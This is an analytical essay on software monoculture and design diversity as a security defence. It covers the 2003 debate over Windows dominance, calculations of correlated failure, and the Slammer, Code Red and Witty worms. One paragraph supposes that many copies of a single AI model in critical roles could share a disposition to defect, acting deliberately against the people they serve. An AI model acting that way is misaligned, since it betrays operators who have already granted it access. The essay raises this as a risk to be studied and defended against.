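# Software monoculture, diversity as a defense, and what they teach about AI in critical roles

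## What a software monoculture is, and the kinds of diversity proposed against it

A software monoculture is a population of computer systems so alike that one flaw or attack affects nearly all of them. The word comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose all of it to a single blight. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2005) thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997. The idea reached the newspapers when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks.

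Monocultures form for good reasons. One system is cheaper to buy and easier to learn and repair than five, and Geer grants that a monoculture allows consistent risk management "exactly because everything is all alike". The usual remedy is diversity, which means using systems that do the same job but differ in ways that can keep a single fault or attack from affecting them all. How well this works depends on what differs, what goes wrong, and how many of the systems must fail before any harm follows.

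Suppose two hundred people in an office use the same mail program, and the program mishandles attachments with very long file names. That flaw can go unnoticed for years. Then somebody builds an attachment whose name makes the program run the sender's code. This is an exploit, a working method of attack that uses a particular flaw. Once the attacker has made it work on one machine, it works on all two hundred with no extra effort.

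The program can also fail without an attacker. If a colleague sends everyone a file with an overlong name and every copy of the program crashes, the office has had a common-mode failure, in which several components fail on the same input or for the same cause. If the malicious attachment mails itself to everyone in each victim's address book, the result is a cascade failure, which spreads from one machine to the next.

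In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer quotes a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that also includes common causes of failure outside the software, such as a single source of power or cooling. In the definition, "more insidious" describes a design fault that makes redundant copies of a program fail under identical conditions.

### More copies and different copies

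Redundancy, which means having more copies than the job requires, is an old and effective defense against parts that wear out. If each of two disks has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. Engineers call this condition failure independence, meaning that one component's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely.

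Copies of a program do not fail independently, because each copy contains the same mistakes. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019) cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. A software error that the program could not handle brought down the backup processor, and the same error brought down the primary processor immediately afterward.

Similarly, an attacker who can exploit one component can exploit its identical copies with almost no extra effort, according to the survey *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments* (2023). *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) presents a model for planning security budgets that allows at most one instance of each type of implementation per component, because a vulnerability in a type typically exposes every instance of it. In this model, the owner pays for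 redundancy with each extra instance and for diversity only once per type, when that type is first introduced into the system.

The NIST guidance *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* defines redundancy as providing "multiple protected instances of critical resources", and diversity as the use of heterogeneity "to minimize common mode failures". A system can have either without the other. Two identical servers are redundant but not diverse. An office where half the staff use one mail program and half use another has diversity without redundancy, because no one has a backup program.

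For an attacker, the difference is in how much effort each new target takes. Coffman and Gearhart describe the ideal case as one where each target takes as much effort to break into as the last, because nothing learned from one helps with the next. They do not expect diversity to achieve this. In the curve they sketch, the effort per target holds steady at first, then falls as the attacker works out what the variants have in common, until diversity makes no difference. The curve is a conjecture, but if it is right, this sort of diversity mostly delays attackers.

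### Four kinds of diversity

The kind of diversity that takes the least effort already exists, because competing firms write browsers, operating systems, firewalls and databases that do much the same work. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, call this natural diversity because it arises without anyone planning it. A system's owner can use it by running different products side by side. Baudry and Monperrus describe a system in which Oberheide and colleagues passed suspicious files to several antivirus engines in parallel, which together detected 98% of 7,220 pieces of malware. However, products with different brand names may still include the same third-party code.

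Design diversity goes further by having separate teams build components for the same task, or by building them with separate methods. Its best-known form is N-version programming, in which N teams each write a program from the same requirements, the programs run in parallel, and a vote selects the majority answer. Recovery blocks, a method from the same period, use the alternatives in turn. A check looks for errors in the result, and a differently written spare runs only if the check finds one. Baudry and Monperrus also report a distinction between leaving the teams alone, in the hope that their programs will differ, and requiring them to use different algorithms or data structures. Coffman and Gearhart judge design diversity often too expensive outside critical systems, and this expense is why researchers turned to automation.

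In artificial diversity, a tool automatically varies copies of one program so that an exploit for one copy fails on another. The tool may be a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. Unlike an ordinary compiler, a diversifying compiler makes some choices at random, so the same source can produce different output each time. It may insert instructions that do nothing, replace *b* + *c* with *b* − (−*c*), or shuffle the order of the functions, without changing the results the program computes.

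One kind of diversity gives each copy of a program a different memory layout. Many modern exploits string together short runs of instructions that the program already contains, and the attacker has to know their addresses. In a copy with a different layout, those addresses hold something else, so the attack may crash the program, and the crash can alert the defender. Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) applies the same idea later, placing a program's parts at random memory addresses each time the program loads. Its strength depends on entropy, the number of random bits an attacker must guess, and each extra bit doubles the possibilities. Randomizing the layout doesn't change the program's logic, so if the programmer forgot to check a password, every copy will still let an intruder in.

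Diversity can also mean varying a single system over time. Moving-target defense changes a system's configuration while it is in use, so that what an attacker learns goes out of date. Baudry and Monperrus credit John Knight with the term "temporal diversity" for one such scheme, in which the defender regularly replaces the key that scrambles a machine's instruction set. They also describe an experiment in which Gorbenko and colleagues switched a service among four operating systems with different known vulnerabilities over several weeks. Unlike the other kinds of diversity, this one does not need several components running at once, but the changes must come quickly. Geer's Lawfare essay makes the related point that software updates protect best when they come faster than opponents can retool.

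### Three sources of failure

Some failures are accidents, such as a disk wearing out, lightning striking a building, or an unusual input reaching a bug. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains that a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault, whereas there is no such certainty about a disk. Still, nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the owner needs probabilities in both cases.

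An outside attacker searches for an input that makes the software fail, and people disagree about whether probabilities still make sense in that case. Geer argues in the Lawfare essay that errors are statistical but exploitation is not, and that nobody can calculate failure times when the risk comes from "sentient opponents" rather than metal fatigue. Littlewood and Strigini reply in effect that even if the attacker knows exactly what he is doing, the system's owner does not know when the next new method of intrusion will succeed. The owner can express that uncertainty as a probability, meaning a strength of belief.

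They concede that attackers who discover a hole may use it intensively, which changes the rate of intrusion, and that extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. It is fair to conclude that probabilities can help compare two designs against an attacker even where nobody should trust the figures themselves. Some defenses also make sense only against an opponent. NIST lists 14 techniques and marks two of them, deception and unpredictability, as specific to adversaries. Diversity and redundancy also help against accidents.

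Finally, a component may itself act against its owner. It needs no exploit, because the owner has already given it access and the other components already accept its messages. The closest case in the older literature is Littlewood and Strigini's subverted server, in which an attacker breaks into one of a set of servers and does local damage that quietly corrupts the whole set. But that attacker still has to find a way in. This source of failure matters for AI systems because organizations may fill many critical roles with copies of one model. If that model is disposed to defect, meaning to deliberately act against the people it is meant to serve, all the copies may share that disposition.

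### Three components, three arrangements

A small calculation with three components shows how much depends on their arrangement. Each has a 0.10 chance, chosen arbitrarily, of being compromised over some period, either because an outsider takes it over or because it turns against its owner unaided.

Suppose first that the components are identical, in the sense that whatever compromises one compromises all. Then either all three are compromised or none is, and the chance of harm is 0.10 however the owner arranges them.

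Now suppose that they are different and fully independent. If the attacker needs only one breach, the owner is safe only when none of the three is breached, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of harm is 0.271. If the attacker needs a majority, he must breach exactly two or all three. There are three possible pairs, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, for a total of 0.027. Adding the 0.001 chance that he breaches all three gives 0.028. If he needs all three, the chance of harm is 0.001.

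| | One breach is enough | Attacker needs a majority | Attacker needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical components | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent components | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

Diversity cuts the risk to about a quarter where the attacker needs a majority and to a hundredth where he needs all three. Where one breach is enough, it nearly triples the risk, because the attacker has three different chances to find a weakness. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cautions that it is unclear whether diversity improves security in every context, and the one-breach column is a simple case where it does not.

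The one-breach figure follows from a general formula, 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, for *y* independent chances of compromise with probability *x* each. Geer used it to argue against monoculture. He assumed that an infection spreads to every machine in a company once it gets inside, and found that a company of 5,000 users has a better than even chance of going down once the individual risk passes about 1 in 7,200. The independent events in his calculation are the users' separate exposures to infection, not differences among their machines. The similarity of the machines matters after the first infection, because the same exploit works on the rest. Connected machines that are alike can therefore become a one-breach arrangement even if nobody designed them that way.

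The number of machines an attacker must compromise can depend on the harm he intends. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the Internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. Any one of them is meant to be enough to keep the service running, so an attacker who wants to silence it must stop all 13. Having to guess a separate password for each would multiply his work by thirteen, but a back door common to all would let him stop them with little more work than stopping one. An attacker who wants to plant false data may need to compromise only one server, if corrupting it can subvert the others.

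Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. Requiring a larger majority before the system acts makes a harmful decision harder to force but any decision easier to block. If three components must all agree, and each independently has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised and can force an action is 0.001. The chance that at least one is compromised and can block every action is 0.271.

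The figures in the independent row also depend on the owner finding three equally good components. If the only alternative available as the third component has a 0.30 chance of compromise, the majority figure rises from 0.028 to 0.064, which is still better than with three identical copies, and the one-breach figure rises to 0.433.

Real components usually lie somewhere between identical and independent. For two components A and B, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that both fail against the next attack as

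P(both fail) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Here θ<sub>A</sub> is A's chance of failing against one particular attack, *Q*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that chance over all possible attacks, and the covariance measures how much the attacks likely to defeat A are also likely to defeat B. If both averages are 0.10, their product is 0.01. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 if the covariance is zero, but it rises to 0.10, the same as for identical copies, if the covariance is 0.09.

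Covariance can arise without any shared code. Suppose attacks come in two equally common kinds, and each of the three components has a 0.19 chance of falling to the kind that is harder to resist and a 0.01 chance of falling to the other. The average is still 0.10, and the components fail independently against any given attack. But the chance that all three fall is 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 expected if failures were independent overall. The chance that at least two fall rises to 0.047, and the chance that at least one falls drops slightly, to 0.249. If the components could coordinate, all three numbers would move further toward 0.10.

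Littlewood and Strigini point out that components with opposite weaknesses would do better than independent ones, since each would hold wherever another failed. If no attack could breach more than one of the three, the majority and all-three figures would be zero, and the one-breach figure would rise to 0.30.

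## The 2003 case against a single operating system, and the replies

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had criticized Microsoft before, published the 2003 report by Geer and colleagues. In its introduction, the CCIA accuses Microsoft of adding complex code to Windows to keep customers away from competitors' products. It also says that the seven authors, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, reached their conclusions independently.

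Geer was then chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) reported that Geer was out of a job the day after the report's release, and that @stake said it had not approved the report. Geer said he lost the job because of the report. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reported that Microsoft and @stake denied that Microsoft had played any role.

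### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from dependence. Power grids, food distribution, air traffic control and banks all rely on networked computers, so an attacker who takes over enough computers can disrupt them all. Geer and colleagues also thought that attackers were gaining power quickly. They assumed that the number of networked computers grew by 50% a year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every eighteen months, which together double the total about every ten months. If attackers can hijack a constant fraction of the machines, their power doubles just as fast. (The authors also put the growth at 2.7 times a year, which would mean doubling in a little over eight months, but their own inputs support the slower figure.)

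In their view, only two kinds of attack threaten a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, and the other is a cascade that spreads from machine to machine. A government can identify its unique targets and assign its best people to guard them, but it cannot do this for the millions of home and office machines at the edge of the network, where most of the growth was taking place and users had the least training.

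Those machines were also nearly all alike. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to the research firm IDC, and another firm put its share above 97%. The worms the authors cite spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines don't help if the same attack reaches them too, so the authors concluded that only a mixture of systems protects against a cascade.

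They blamed lock-in for customers' failure to spread the risk themselves. Microsoft tied Office, its browser and the operating system together through complex, undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so a competitor could not easily replace one piece. Customers who wanted to leave still had to exchange documents with people who used Office. The authors saw no technical need for tying the products together this way. Apple's Safari browser gave the Macintosh the same benefits that Microsoft's browser gave Windows, and Apple had built it on an easily replaced library.

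The last premise concerns complexity. Estimates put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competitors'. Using a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, the authors inferred that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws, though nobody had counted them. The evidence about repairs was better. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches that year by September 16, about one every six days, and many users could not keep up. Some did not know how to install the patches, and the operators of critical systems could not risk an untested change.

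The complexity premise is a complaint about Microsoft in particular, and the case against monoculture does not depend on it. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," Geer told Olavsrud's publication. A smaller and better-written system would have fewer flaws, but each flaw would still affect nearly every machine.

### The remedies

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to make it easier for customers to leave Microsoft. The company would have to publish the specifications of the main interfaces in Windows and Office, foster alternative sources of the same functions, and work out future interfaces with other vendors. They also suggested forbidding Microsoft to release Office for Windows until equally good Linux and Macintosh versions were out, and giving customers an effective right to sue over harm from security flaws. They did not want regulators to split Microsoft into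 an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies.

Geer and his co-authors proposed that governments and critical industries let no operating system run on more than 50% of their machines. They claimed that this would "moot monoculture risk", which is hard to believe, because an attack that took down half the machines in a country's banks would still be a disaster. Two years later, Geer himself cited a lower threshold, from simulations by Sean Gorman at George Mason University in which outcomes worsened sharply when a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines.

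It was hard to go far below the cap because the market offered few operating systems. Bradner (2004), who had also warned about monocultures, thought it nearly impossible to find more than three for personal computers, and called the talk of danger "accurate but irrelevant".

The number of systems needed to stop an outbreak depends on how the attack spreads. Suppose that each infected machine reaches five others before its owner cleans it up, and infects those that run the same system. If 94% of machines run that system, each infection causes 4.7 more, and if 50% do, it causes 2.5 more. The outbreak grows in both cases. It dies out only if the share is below 20%, because each infection then causes fewer than one more. Kletnieks (2004), in *Diversity as defense*, imagined a market of ten products with 10% each, which would be diverse enough in this example. But the figure of five is arbitrary,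 and a worm that tries thousands of addresses could spread through a much rarer system.

### Was there a monoculture at all?

Marcus Ranum, a security expert, answered the report with an essay denying that a monoculture existed. He argued that although his computer ran Windows, its security depended on a combination of patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files that few other machines shared. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*, quoted this passage and replied that Ranum was confusing a monoculture with a set of clones. Geer defined a monoculture as beginning at "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", which people may recognize only after they have crossed it. On this view, the differences between Ranum's computer and others matter only if they stop an exploit, as an extra firewall rule might but an extra gadget on the desk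 would not.

Schneier later moved some way toward Ranum's view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, part of a 2010 exchange with Ranum, he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, or 1% at most. He attributed this to updated antivirus software, locked-down networks and other local differences of the kind Ranum had described.

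The Storm figure is good evidence that machines running the same system do not all get infected together, but it does not show which differences protected the machines that escaped. This matters because some protections may not work against the next attack. Antivirus updates, for instance, protect against a worm that somebody has already caught and studied, but Geer worried more about flaws that nobody had published. In 2004 he noted that every worldwide outbreak so far had used a flaw that was already public, and he inferred that professionals were holding others in reserve. When part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked that February, people found vulnerabilities in it within a week. Geer concluded that several national laboratories must have found them long before, which is plausible, but he had no direct evidence.

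### Popular systems and clever attackers

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued that any popular system attracts attackers. According to Olavsrud, Gartenberg pointed to the previous year's advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which warned of security flaws. Linux or other open-source software figured in 16 out of 29. He also pointed out that Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple held a double-digit share of the market. A company that ran several systems would therefore take on the security problems of all of them.

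Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) gives two reasons why common products suffer more from malicious software. They attract more attackers, and each attempt to spread is more likely to find a machine it can infect. If Windows and Linux each had half the market, attackers might well target both, but a worm written for one would fail on about half of the machines it tried. Counting advisories cannot capture this limit on how far one attack can spread.

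Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, raised the harder problem that an intelligent adversary can prepare for more than one system. He estimated that defeating two different systems takes an attacker about twice the effort of defeating one, and that deploying two costs the defender about twice as much as deploying one. If both estimates are right, adding a second system roughly doubles the burden on both sides, and the side with more resources keeps its advantage.

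Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at the USENIX conference in Boston in June 2004. Charney's main example was the Slammer worm, which infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the Internet but still measurably affected the network's performance. He argued that if so few machines could do such broad harm, the world would have to diversify operating systems "not into two but into millions".

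Geer partly answered this in his speech, arguing that attackers in a more diverse world would need far more skill to keep the access they had, so there would be fewer of them. But this does not address the skilled attacker who needs only a few machines. Charney's argument is sound for harm that travels through something everyone shares, such as a network clogged with traffic, but much weaker for harm to the infected machines themselves. If a worm erases the disks of every machine it infects, and half the machines run a system it cannot infect, that half keeps its data.

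The two men also disagreed about the comparison with biology. Geer relied on it throughout, with examples from potato blight to gut bacteria, and claimed that anyone who denied that nature's lessons apply to computers bore the burden of proof. According to Geer, Charney had countered on earlier occasions that mutation is random, whereas virus writers have intentions. Geer answered that intention only speeds up the selection of successful attacks. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, suggests that the case for diversity may be even stronger in computing than in biology, because attackers choose their targets and can expect more spectacular results from a monoculture.

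But the comparison can't be used to work out the numbers the dispute depends on, such as how many operating systems would be enough. Ed Felten, whose account is quoted in *The monoculture debate*, thought Geer relied on the comparison too heavily. About two thirds of the few hundred people present appeared to side with Geer in favoring more alternatives to Microsoft, and a show of hands before and after the debate confirmed a majority for diversity, as IT World Canada (2004) reported. Fisher found that many of them nonetheless agreed with more of Charney's points than they had expected.

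### Secrecy and survival

In 2005 Halvar Flake, who writes exploits, argued that diversity would make his work easier. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes his example of a company that stores copies of a valuable file on a random handful of its computers. If those computers all run the same operating system, he needs an exploit for that system. If they run several, an exploit for any of them will do, so he can pick the weakest. Diversity increases the risk in cases like this, where one breach is enough.

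*Thoughts on Monoculture* replies that Flake assumed the goal was secrecy. If the company instead wants the file to survive, running several operating systems helps. A destructive worm that wipes every disk it can reach would destroy every copy if all the machines ran one system, but copies on other systems would remain if the company ran several. Flake and his critic are both right, because stealing any one copy exposes a secret, while a file survives as long as one copy remains.

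A company can get some of this protection without a second operating system by keeping offline backups. Securosis, discussing Ranum's side of the 2010 exchange, attributes the Internet's resilience to companies being much better at disaster recovery than at security. But backups restore files after an attack and do not keep a service running during it. In ambulance dispatch, an outage of a few hours may do all the harm, even if the files are recovered.

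### Geer's envelope

Geer returned to the subject in December 2005 with two rough calculations. The first estimates how many of the world's computers attackers already controlled. He took a figure from the security firm Symantec, that attackers were adding 30,000 machines a day to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under common control. Multiplying the number of new cases per day by the number of days each one lasts gives the number infected at any time. Geer assumed that owners took 100 days to repair or reload a machine and that the world had 200 million PCs:

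(30,000 × 100) / 200,000,000 = 3,000,000 / 200,000,000 = 1.5%

Geer's answer was 15%, but his printed formula has 30,000 as 30 × 10<sup>4</sup> instead of 3 × 10<sup>4</sup>. A reader spotted the error the same day Schneier (2005) linked to the article in *Monocultures and Operating Systems*. Other readers suspected that the printer had dropped a decimal point, but Geer also gives 15% in the text and remarks that it "feels high". The figure would be right only if infections lasted 1,000 days on average or attackers captured 300,000 machines a day. In 2006, eWEEK (2006) was still reporting an estimate by Geer of more than 15%, based on Symantec's numbers.

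The second is the single-company calculation, in which a company with 5,000 users has an even chance of a company-wide infection if each user's risk is about 1 in 7,200. The arithmetic is right, and for 100,000 users the figure is about 1 in 144,000. Geer then converted these risks into numbers of infected websites. If roughly 3,500 of the 25 million or so websites carried an infection, and each of the 5,000 employees visited one site at random, the company would have an even chance of infection. For a company with 100,000 users, about 175 infected sites would be enough.

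Another reader objected that the calculation treats employees' risks as independent, even though employees don't visit sites at random. If everyone reads the same news site, they tend to be exposed together, and the formula overstates the chance that anything gets in. In the extreme case where all 5,000 share a single exposure, the chance is 1 in 7,200 instead of 1 in 2.

The calculation doesn't include diversity, which is a bigger gap for Geer's purposes, and a company can stop an infection from spreading through it in more than one way. A third reader asked whether a company would find it easier to support ten operating systems or to keep one and split its network into ten parts separated by firewalls.

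Suppose the company divides its 5,000 users into ten groups of 500 that cannot infect each other, and each user's risk stays at 1 in 7,200. The chance that at least one group goes down is still about 50%. But each group has only a 6.7% chance of going down, so on average the company loses 6.7% of its machines instead of 50%. The result is the same whether firewalls or different operating systems separate the groups, as long as the attack cannot cross. Firewalls are much cheaper to run, but an attack that gets through them can exploit the same flaw on the other side.

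### The price of diversity

The objection that carried most weight with companies was cost. Dave Aucsmith made it in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). He pointed out that many companies write their own applications and would have to rewrite them for each operating system they used. Airlines limit the types of aircraft they buy to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of one type. Aucsmith also argued that living things vary in their defenses while sharing much of their basic chemistry, and that computers likewise combine varied antivirus software and firewalls with standard interfaces.

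Geer accepted standard interfaces. In the 2004 debate he distinguished a protocol, an agreed way for programs to communicate, from the programs that carry it out. Many different programs can follow one protocol, and the problem arises when everyone uses the same program. He agreed with his opponents on cost and added, "if you think security is expensive, try insecurity". He also thought uniformity had a cost companies overlooked, the labor of the administrators who keep the machines running.

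The airline example works for a single company. If a defect grounds one airline's fleet, passengers can fly with another airline that bought different aircraft. When nearly every company buys the same product, there is no such alternative, and no buyer has a reason to provide one. Freedom to Tinker explains that each new user of a popular product makes it a slightly better target, which raises the risk for the other users, who have no practical way to pay the newcomer to choose differently. The monoculture may still be efficient if the benefits of compatibility outweigh this risk, but companies' preference for it does not prove that they do.

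Geer saw only two choices, consistent risk management of a monoculture or avoiding monoculture "in the name of survivability". *The Evolution of Security* (Geer, 2007) acknowledges that identical machines are easy enough to manage that automation might cover them all, but adds that their protection has to be flawless. Geer preferred the example of honeybees, whose queens put themselves in some danger to mate with about a dozen males. In the experiment he cites, genetically mixed colonies caught an infection as often as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived it. Likewise, the company with ten separate groups is infected as often as before but loses less each time.

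Companies mostly chose to standardize. Continental Airlines considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003, but decided against it because each system would need its own specialists, according to eWEEK. That same year, the research firm Gartner recommended that organizations use other platforms in certain areas as a defense, according to RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003). But by 2006 Gartner analyst John Pescatore was telling eWEEK, "The economics says to standardize, standardize, standardize." Schneier told eWEEK that monoculture was attractive "because it is cheaper", though he still thought it less secure.

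His 2010 essay also treats cost as part of security. It says that running two systems doesn't cost twice as much as running one but does require more expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know them less well. He also argues that diversity protects potatoes in South America because there are hundreds of varieties, whereas "two is little better than one". That is roughly right for the fast-spreading worm in the example above, since an outbreak still grows when the vulnerable system has a 50% share, but it underestimates how many machines survive.

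### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and an effort to advise the US Air Force shows which facts were missing. The Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and a workshop of experts considered the risks in October 2007. Schneider (2008) wrote up the findings with his Cornell colleague Ken Birman in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which divides attacks into classes by who introduced the weakness.

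| Attack | Weakness it uses | Effect of uniform systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | An administrator or user set the machine up badly | Helps the defender, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology attack | A programmer or designer made an error | Helps the attacker, because every machine has the same error |
| Trust attack | Machines on a network trust one another too much | Helps the defender, because a mixed network offers more ways in |

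The participants advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops and to add artificial diversity, such as the memory randomization in Windows Vista, against technology attacks. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends the same combination. The advice depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind. The participants believed they were but had no data, and suggested that the US National Security Agency could check. They also knew of no principled way to measure how diverse a set of systems is.

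With good records of attacks, researchers could fill the first of these gaps. They could also test Ranum's claim against Geer's by measuring what fraction of similar machines one exploit compromises, and they could compare companies with one system to companies with several to see whether the loss of expertise that Schneier fears leads to more break-ins. Data from real outbreaks could confirm or refute Gorman's 43%, which came from a simulation. eWEEK's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* observed in 2006 that the report's "massive, cascading failures" had not yet happened, but three years without a failure is only weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

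Other disagreements would remain even with perfect records. Charney objected to "forced diversity" because he thought the market should decide which products succeed, whereas Geer and colleagues wanted governments to step in where the market had failed. Better figures could show how much risk each buyer of Windows imposes on everyone else, but a government would still have to decide whether to make buyers pay for that risk. It would also have to decide whether a power company should accept higher costs, or more ways for a thief to get in, so that some of its machines are more likely to keep running.

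## Worms, shared flaws and outages in deployed systems

Slammer, the worm Charney cited against Geer in their 2004 debate, spread faster than any worm before it, and researchers recorded its first minutes in detail. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server 2000. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier.

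Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Their technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. The total is a minimum because errors in the worm's random-number generator meant some copies never contacted the addresses the team was monitoring. Geer and colleagues gave a much larger figure, saying that Slammer and the earlier worm Nimda had attacked "millions" of Windows computers, but a worm attacks many more machines than it infects.

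Slammer did its damage by flooding networks, since it carried no instructions to destroy anything. Each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Airlines canceled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals at the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington. At many infected sites, the flood cut off every computer that shared the connection, including those that didn't run SQL Server. Running different software protected those computers from the infection but not from the outage, which supports Charney's point.

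### Why the vulnerable share sets the speed

Slammer found new victims by sending copies of itself to random addresses. The Internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 57,000 reached one of them. Early on, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second and therefore found a victim about every 14 seconds. Because each victim then did the same, the infected population should have doubled about every 10 seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, which would fit a vulnerable population of about 88,000. That is plausible because 75,000 is a minimum.

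Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had set out the general model the year before:

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the number of victims each infected machine finds per unit of time at the start. For a given scanning speed, *K* is proportional to the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. While *a* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*K* units of time. As *a* approaches 1, most of the vulnerable machines the worm reaches are already infected, and growth stops. The model assumes that all infected machines scan equally fast and leaves out firewalls and patching during the outbreak.

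Suppose half the owners of those 75,000 machines had run a different database program. Each attempt would be half as likely to succeed, so *K* would halve and the doubling time would rise to 17 seconds. The figures below come from the model and assume the worm starts on one machine.

| | 75,000 vulnerable machines | 37,500 vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 17 seconds |
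| Infected after two minutes | about 14,000 | about 130 |
| Time to infect 90% | 2.7 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Infected in the end | 75,000 | 37,500 |

Diversity would have spared half the machines, but the delay would have been too short to help human defenders. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick for people, but Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could long before then. In this model, infecting 90% of the vulnerable machines would take an hour only if there were about 2,600 of them, or 3.5% of the minimum that Moore and colleagues counted.

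The delay would help an automatic defense much more. If filters everywhere had begun blocking the worm after two minutes, it would have infected about 130 machines in the mixed population and about 14,000 in the uniform one. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer's speed that defenses had to become automatic, and these figures suggest that automatic defenses and diversity would strengthen each other.

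The model no longer holds once the worm fills the network. If 75,000 machines each made 4,000 attempts a second, the total would be 300 million a second, but the measured total leveled off at a little over 55 million after about three minutes. Many connections had no capacity left, and some networks shut down under the load. The last part of the outbreak was therefore slower than the table suggests. Halving the number of vulnerable machines might also have slowed this part by less than half, since fewer infected machines would have been sharing the same connections.

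Code Red, an earlier worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, gives some field evidence that the share of vulnerable machines affects how fast a worm spreads. It spread on July 19, 2001, shut itself off at midnight UTC, and started again on August 1. Each infected server initially found about 1.8 others per hour in July, but only about 0.7 in August. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that patching had cut the number of vulnerable servers to less than 40% of its earlier level. In the model, this lengthens the early doubling time from 23 minutes to 59. Because they inferred the drop from the slower spread and did not count patched servers, the result is consistent with the model but does not independently test it. The evidence also concerns patching rather than the use of different products, although any machine the worm cannot infect slows its spread in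 the same way.

### A rare product and a worm for two kinds of machine

Slammer's speed led Moore and colleagues to warn that less popular software was no longer safe. A worm that fast could infect every machine in a population of 20,000 or fewer in under an hour. People had thought that so few machines would be hard to find by random search.

In March 2004, the Witty worm spread through a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems, a company much smaller than Microsoft. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, and that the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes. It then overwrote random parts of their disks until they crashed. The outbreak began the day after the company announced the flaw and released a fix, so even careful users had almost no time to install it.

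Whoever released Witty gave it a head start. The researchers saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for the worm to have found by random search. They concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled those machines. Staniford and colleagues had described the use of target lists two years earlier, noting that a worm spends most of its time reaching the first 10,000 or so machines.

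At the outbreak's peak, the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second. At that rate, the spread model predicts that infecting 90% of the vulnerable machines would take 71 minutes from a single starting point and 42 minutes from 110. The actual outbreak was close to the second figure. A worm spreads more slowly when the product it targets is rare, but an attacker can make up much of that time by starting from a prepared list of targets.

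The Witty worm is good evidence that choosing an uncommon product doesn't make its users safe, but the product's rarity did protect everyone else. Witty could reach only 12,000 machines. The same code could have wiped many millions of disks if the flaw had been in a product on half the world's computers.

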